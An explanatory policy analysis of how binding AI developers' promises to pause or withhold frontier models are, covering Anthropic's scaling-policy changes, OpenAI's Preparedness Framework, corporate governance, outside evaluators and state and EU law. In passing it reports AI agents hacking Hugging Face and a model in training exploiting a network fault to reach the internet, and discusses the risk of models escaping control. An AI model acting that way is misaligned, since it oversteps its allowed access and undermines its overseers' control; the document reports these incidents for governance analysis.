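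*Decoding Intentions* also led to a dispute at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Sam Altman reprimanded her by email and said the paper put the company at risk during an FTC investigation. Toner later said that Altman lied to other board members to try to force her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board briefly dismissed him in November 2023. According to Toner, its members had already been seriously discussing his removal, so the paper was at most one of several causes.

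### How much breaking a promise has to cost

A simple inequality connects the cost of breaking a promise with the chance of getting caught. Let *G* be what a developer gains by releasing a model early, and *p* the chance that outsiders see the breach. If they do, the developer pays a penalty *F* and loses *R* through damage to its reputation. Its expected loss is *p*(*F* + *R*), so a developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

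*p*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*.

Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that *G* is 900, *R* is 500 and *p* is 0.6. Without a penalty, the developer expects to lose 0.6 × 500 = 300, which is less than the 900 it would gain, so it releases the model. To make the promise hold, *F* + *R* must reach 900 ÷ 0.6 = 1,500, so the penalty *F* must be at least 1,000.

| Chance that outsiders see a breach | Smallest sufficient penalty ($ million) |
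|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,750 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 500 |
| 1.0 | 400 |

Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 halves the penalty needed. A developer could do this by letting an outside laboratory run the tests and publish the results, or by protecting employees who report a breach. This may be easier than arranging a $1 billion penalty, which a small company couldn't pay anyway. But better monitoring isn't enough by itself. Even if outsiders were certain to see a breach, the developer would gain $900 million from it and lose only $500 million through damage to its reputation.

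Vague conditions lower *p*, the chance that outsiders recognize a broken promise. Everybody can see the release, but outsiders must also learn how the model performed and agree that it failed. Suppose a developer promises to hold back a model until it withstands a month of attempts by outside experts to get a working attack from it, but releases it after it fails. If there is an 80% chance that the results become public, and a 75% chance that people who see them agree the developer broke its promise, *p* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

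If the developer had promised only "adequate safeguards", the results would be just as likely to become public, but it could argue that its safeguards were adequate despite the successful attack. If the chance of agreement that it broke its promise fell to 25%, *p* would fall to 0.2 and the penalty needed would rise to $4 billion.

The other numbers can change after the developer makes its promise. If an approaching rival launch doubles *G* to 1,800, the penalty needed at *p* = 0.6 rises from 1,000 to 2,500, so a penalty of 1,000 would no longer be enough. Setting the penalty as a share of the revenue from the forbidden release would help, because it would grow with the temptation to release.

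A developer that sincerely wants to avoid the harm can be held to its promise with a smaller penalty. If it would give up 300 to avoid the harm, the expected loss has to cover only the remaining 600, and a penalty of 500 is enough. But outsiders can't measure how much a developer cares, and its managers may change, so it is safer to set the penalty as if the developer cared only about money. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, came to a similar view after serving on the board. Hetzner quotes their conclusion that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

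### When the condition is wrong

A penalty large enough to prevent a harmful release will also prevent a useful one if the developer has chosen the wrong condition. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until it refuses 99% of requests for code that exploits a software flaw. The company then learns that most people who make these requests are security staff testing their own systems, and that checking users' identities would stop more criminals. If the company can't revise its promise, it must either withhold the model or train it to refuse the people it could help most.

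Patell and Guest raise a related worry that technology that could fix an AI system's behaviour permanently could also preserve badly chosen principles. A developer's promise is easier to undo, but a severe penalty for breaking it can make a badly chosen promise harder to abandon.

A developer can make its promise to hold back conditional, so that it doesn't have to wait for safeguards against a dangerous ability its model turns out not to have. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for AI's risks without slowing development unnecessarily. But the developer still has to choose in advance which warning sign will trigger the commitment and which safeguard it will then require, when it knows least about the model.

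After OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, Toner argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period, Axios reported. This is sensible, because a fixed delay can be too short for a serious fault and needlessly long for a minor one. But someone still has to decide how much time is enough, and Axios found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would wait that long under market pressure.

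Exact promises can also create security problems. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns of a tension between transparency and security. If a developer publishes every test its model must pass, attackers can learn which tricks the tests miss. The developer could instead publish the standard and give the detailed tests only to an independent laboratory, which would report whether the model passed.

A developer also needs a way to correct a mistaken condition without dropping it as soon as it becomes expensive. It could publish the proposed change with its reasons, ask a body with no financial interest in the release to approve it, and apply the new condition only to models it has not yet trained. The company in the January example would then have to finish testing its current model, but could use a better test for the next one. If waiting was doing serious harm, the outside body could allow an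 exception. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, a researcher at the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". This procedure would give a company a better answer to that charge, though it would not satisfy every critic.

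## Company safety policies and their promises to pause

The largest AI developers have published frontier safety policies, in which they set out the safeguards a highly capable model needs before they train it further or release it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. A company can rewrite its policy at any time, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

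### From threshold to pause

A policy starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company tests whether its models have reached the threshold, and any model that has needs particular safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic uses ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and stronger security.

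OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. According to The Decoder, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

The policy also has to specify what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. A promise to pause matters most in that situation because it can force the company to give up a launch.

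Promises to pause depend on good testing. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could have made a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, but outsiders could judge it for themselves because the rule was exact and Anthropic published its review.

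### How Anthropic's wording changed

In 2023 Anthropic wrote, in a passage PC Gamer quoted, that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used firmer wording, calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the same sentence.

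Anthropic now describes its old promise as applying regardless of what other developers did. That slightly overstates it, because a footnote in the 2024 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Still, this was only an exception until February 2026, when Anthropic built the whole policy around it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it says the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

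Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, two years of progress in one would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

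Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define, and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, steady progress doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

The table shows what Anthropic has promised under version 3.4 once it has a highly capable model, or is about to.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
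|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
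| Too little information to tell | Use its best judgement |

If Anthropic is ahead, it will hold back only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which commits it only to considering a pause. It has also made going ahead harder by requiring the board and the company's oversight trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic must also explain what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

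### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason against pausing alone is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Another reason is that Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now asks for a convincing argument that a model is safe.

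Many critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

The timing gives the critics a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic loosened the policy before a rival had forced it to, and as the old rules were starting to become demanding. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Two weeks before the change, it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

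Announcing the change in advance was still better than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it under pressure, because other developers and governments at least learned that they couldn't count on Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its progress in public. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goal was specific and useful, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and marked the result, and missing it would not have delayed any model.

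### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

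Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI requires its filters to stop 99% of requests for help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 70% and still have the safer model. It could argue that this adds little risk because attackers would use the rival's model instead. A third company with a similar clause could then drop to 65%. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment would let people see this happening but wouldn't prevent it.

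OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It started rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, and applied the new safeguards before it had finished, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Staff had to stop work that didn't meet the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

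On 20 September a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as a goal and said it was still working on a framework.

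OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model leaves research for employee use and another before its public release. These rules cover dangers that a condition on release would miss. But OpenAI wrote them after its models had caused trouble, and it still judges its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and The Decoder notes that management makes the final decisions.

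### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also starts from dangerous abilities, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the framework improves on the previous version, partly because of a stricter security standard. But it calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

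In its February 2025 update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help to develop safe AI. Informing a government could lead someone outside the company to intervene, but a promise to do so is much weaker than a promise to stop, and "aim to" weakens it further.

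Google had already signed a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

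The Seoul promise did not depend on what rivals did, so Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could reply that companies set their own thresholds, and that it considers a risk intolerable only if its own models add substantially to what rivals already cause. That reading would fit the wording but make the promise much weaker than it sounds.

### Whether companies keep voluntary pledges

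The most direct evidence concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, using a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

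A company that scored zero may still have had good security for its weights and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. So the study shows only how much the public could verify, which was very little on one of the most important commitments.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the promises, not whether the companies kept them. A company could follow a vague policy perfectly and still take large risks.

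### Were the 2026 refusals required?

Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The company held the model back because of its hacking skills, and the policy has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before Anthropic announced the model. The four thresholds in the July version cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's log of changes between April and July lists no removal of a threshold for cyberattacks.

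Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Anthropic used that freedom when it withheld Mythos Preview. Someone relying on the written thresholds would have expected a release, and Anthropic could have reversed its decision a week later without breaking the policy.

It is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a fixed rule or at its own discretion. In November, OpenAI gave the model as an example of holding back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which suggests that the model had failed a requirement. But OpenAI shelved it on 28 September, the same day it said that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI may have had an exact internal rule, but it did not point to any published test that the model had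 failed.

OpenAI's written rules had more effect in the case of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the company paused parts of its work on the model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had identified this danger before it had the model, so it didn't have to decide then whether such an ability was serious.

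Anthropic paused too, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. On 30 November it announced that it had stopped the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No incident had prompted the training delay, and Anthropic would extend it if unhappy with its progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

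Anthropic held back in 2026 even though its written rules did not require it to, so a weak policy doesn't prove that a company will be reckless. But these decisions depended on the people in charge and the pressures on them. The pauses were also fairly short, and the 2026 one may have hurt the company less than it seemed to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. None of this shows what a company would do if waiting meant losing its place among the leading developers.

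Outsiders can at least see when a company changes a written rule. Critics could compare Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies and see what the company had removed. If Anthropic had abandoned an unwritten intention to pause, nobody outside the company would have known.

### Should a promise depend on rivals?

There is a good case for a conditional promise. Nobody can plan around an unconditional promise that everyone expects a company to abandon under pressure, so a narrower promise that the company will keep is more useful. Holding back may also achieve nothing once a rival has released an equivalent model without safeguards. OpenAI has made a related argument for common standards, so that careful developers don't fall behind. It said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

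Competition is the main reason to want a promise to pause. A company loses little by delaying when it is far ahead or when its rivals are all careful too. Anthropic promises to delay in both of these situations, but not when a careless rival is close behind and the company is most tempted to rush.

Conditional promises can also fail when both companies would prefer to wait. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and each has good safeguards but can't see the other's. Neither has a clear lead or strong evidence that its rival is careful, so rules like Anthropic's don't require either to delay. If an inspector both trusted could report on their safeguards, the same rules would require each to match the other's safeguards.

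How much a rival's conduct should matter depends on the danger. A criminal who can already misuse a rival's model gains little from access to a second one. But the risk of a model escaping its developer's control grows with each model. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Either company can therefore nearly halve the risk by stopping, even if the other continues.

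Anthropic answers that its presence makes other companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the example, Anthropic's presence would have to cut its rival's risk from 2% to nothing to offset the risk it adds. If the rival's risk were 10%, cutting it to about 8.2% would be enough. The argument is therefore stronger when the rival is reckless, but it requires a reckless company to take notice of what Anthropic does.

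A better conditional promise would let a company relax its safeguards against misuse only after a rival had released an equivalent capability, and would make no exception for models the company might not be able to control. Amodei comes close to an unconditional promise about safety when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Anthropic could make the promise much more useful by publishing in advance which test results would change his mind.

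## Ownership, audit and law as outside constraints

A company's managers can rewrite its safety policy, so a promise to withhold a system is firmer when someone outside the company can enforce it. Te Hiku's licence gives a community that power over recordings of its language. The large AI developers answer to shareholders, auditors, attorneys general and courts, among others. How much each of these can do depends on what authorizes them to act and who can revoke that authority.

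### Anthropic's public benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

This status makes it safer for the directors to hold a model back. Shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over a cancelled launch against any Delaware company, because courts there usually defer to directors' business judgement, and a public purpose gives the directors a further defence. Anthropic also warned investors before selling them shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the share price, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*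 reported.

It is much harder to use public benefit corporation status to make a reluctant board hold back. Under Delaware's corporation law, people harmed by a model can't sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. At the offer price of $83, its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost $22 billion. A charity can now qualify to sue with about 24,000 shares. It would probably still lose, because directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. A board that released a risky model because a careless rival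 was close behind could probably meet that standard.

A company can also give up the status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough once the board proposes the change.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single Class T share that pays them nothing and that they can't sell, but it lets them choose directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they elect four of the seven. The seven co-founders control another special share with 50.1% of the vote on other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote either group.

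The trust's fourth seat is less secure than its other three. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three seats by itself. For the fourth, held by the seventh director, it makes a nomination, but the board's nominating committee must agree to the director's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control this committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

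Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it is dangerous. Each side can replace its three directors with people who share its view, so the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees can't remove the director without the committee's consent. The trust therefore has a working majority only while the founders accept its choice for the last seat.

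The trustees also can't order the company to withhold a model. They would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then instruct the chief executive, and the model could launch before they finished. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the company's behavior over several years than to stopping one release. Its most direct role comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which requires the trust to approve some risk reports, but the company wrote that policy and can change it.

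Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust itself without the trustees' agreement. If that rule survived the listing, the founders could use their 50.1% to block such an amendment, which protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it dependent on the founders. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to somebody outside the mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in that case.

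### What the stock market changes

Outside investors can't vote to make Anthropic release a model, but they can sell their shares. The Tech Portal reports that the company has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised about $79 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, for a total of roughly $237 billion. That is more than three times its commitments for the next year, so Anthropic can afford a pause of a few months. But its total commitments are nearly four times what it has, so a pause of several years could ruin it unless suppliers agreed to wait.

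Staff have a stake in the share price too. Most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, but non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately. Cancelling a launch during that period could cost the people making the decision a lot of money. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price, but a founder can also want a high price in order to fund a cause.

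Going public has one clear benefit for outsiders, because a company selling shares has to describe its risks. Zvi's *AI #193* quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its models would then count as "highly capable" under the policy, and its remaining promises to delay would take effect. Companies list many risks that never happen, so this doesn't show that Anthropic expected to cross the threshold soon. But the disclosure gives outsiders a basis for asking what the company would do in that case.

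OpenAI chose not to go public in 2026. Sam Altman said in September that doing so would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026).

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has replaced one structure that was meant to restrain it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that a nonprofit fully controlled the business and that "binding legal commitments" capped what investors and employees could earn. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

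OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, because they supervise charities, and it accepted conditions in return. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

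The committee's power is more direct than the Anthropic trust's because it can act without replacing anybody, waiting for a threshold or showing that the company has broken a rule. The attorneys general are also outsiders with the authority to sue, whereas a shareholder with a complaint about Anthropic's public purpose would have to pay for the lawsuit.

The committee's weakness is that it depends on people close to the company. When OpenAI made the agreements, most of the nonprofit's directors also served on the company's board. The committee also learns about a model mostly from the staff who built it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the committee would overrule management, because the company's head of safety systems explained the decision, and by her account management supported it.

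OpenAI can't drop the arrangement without notice, since it agreed to tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. But the profit caps had also seemed binding, and they lasted only two years after Altman described them to the Senate. A future attorney general may care less about AI safety, or may accept a weaker committee in exchange for something else.

### A company with nothing to sell

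Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company described a safe superintelligence as its "one goal and one product" and planned to sell nothing before building it. SSI says this business model insulates its safety work from short-term commercial pressures.

The plan removes several reasons to rush. A company without customers has no launch date to meet and doesn't lose sales when a rival releases a better chatbot. Sutskever also argues that it saves money for research, because his competitors spend much of their computing power serving customers and need large sales and engineering teams.

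But SSI has no product to withhold, so its plan avoids temptation but is not yet a refusal. SSI also has not published any condition that an outsider could enforce. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in a November 2025 interview whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered, "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because it could be valuable for people to see powerful AI working in the world.

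His second reason is a serious objection to SSI's original plan. Patel pointed out that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. Sutskever replied that SSI would release its system gradually in any case, but said he now placed more importance on releasing AI in stages and in advance. If he is right, a company that stays silent until it has finished could leave everyone else unprepared.

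Investors may also lose patience. SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel, and Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts its total reported funding at $8 billion by October 2026. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. Sutskever had already explained why he might want an early product, so releasing one wouldn't necessarily mean that SSI had given in to investors. But nobody outside the company could have stopped him from changing the plan.

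### Evaluators with an employee's access

Most outside testers see a finished model for a few weeks, on terms the developer sets. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026). Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same.

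Such access could reveal what testing a finished model can't. An evaluator inside OpenAI in September could have seen GPT-6.1 Astra's test results before the company announced anything, and checked whether GPT-6.2 met the standard its predecessor had failed. An evaluator could also see a model the company uses internally and never plans to release.

By 19 November OpenAI had announced a version of this arrangement. The blogger Zvi called its evaluators "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*, and later wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them. He seems to think OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. One commentator's wording isn't enough to settle whether it did. That depends on details such as which systems the evaluators can open and whether they can talk to staff without a manager present.

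Even if evaluators had complete access, the company would still make the decision. In the inequality for when a promise holds, evaluators raise the chance that outsiders see a breach, but they don't add a penalty. Their effect depends on whether they can publish what they find. An evaluator who can report only to management gives the company better information, but the public won't learn about a problem that management ignores.

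The developer can also end the arrangement. If an evaluator's contract lasts a year and the developer decides whether to renew it, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient as renewal approaches. A contract would be stronger if the developer paid several years' fees in advance, let someone else choose the evaluator, and agreed that the evaluator could announce any early dismissal. At a listed company, the contract would also need rules about confidential information, because an evaluator who learns that a launch will fail knows something that could move the share price.

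The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals with some of the same problems at Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that it sets out four layers of oversight but relies on the companies to regulate themselves. The Associated Press reported that the layers include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

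A shared commitment to outside audit is useful, especially from companies that hadn't made one before. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most. The president could put pressure on a signatory through his control of government contracts and export policy, but whether he did would depend on what he wanted at the time, and Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

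### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for developers of the most advanced AI models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

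SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

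SB 53 gives a company's own rules some legal force. If a developer's framework says it will withhold a model until the model passes a test, and the developer releases the model after it fails, California's attorney general can sue. But the developer chooses what to put in the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a promise that appears only in that policy is harder to enforce.

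The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.96 billion. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to make hundreds of millions from an early release. A public lawsuit over a false safety report would probably be a stronger deterrent, because customers and investors would read the evidence.

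New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition before the law was final.

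This left both states with laws that require honesty and preparation. A developer can accurately report its model's dangers to California, follow a weak framework and still release the model. SB 53 would give the attorney general little basis to sue, although other laws might apply if someone got hurt.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

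Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time they put the model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta didn't, but it still has to obey the Act. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code shares some of the weakness of the companies' own policies, although a regulator can ask to see the reasoning.

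Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate a model, request that its developer restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, but these powers are the closest thing in any of these laws to a power to block a release. The Commission will usually use them after a model is released, which is adequate for a paid service but much less useful for published weights.

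European fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The calculation uses the previous financial year, which matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Three per cent of these figures is $75 million and about $1 billion, so a maximum fine that looks modest against this year's sales could become a serious threat a year later.

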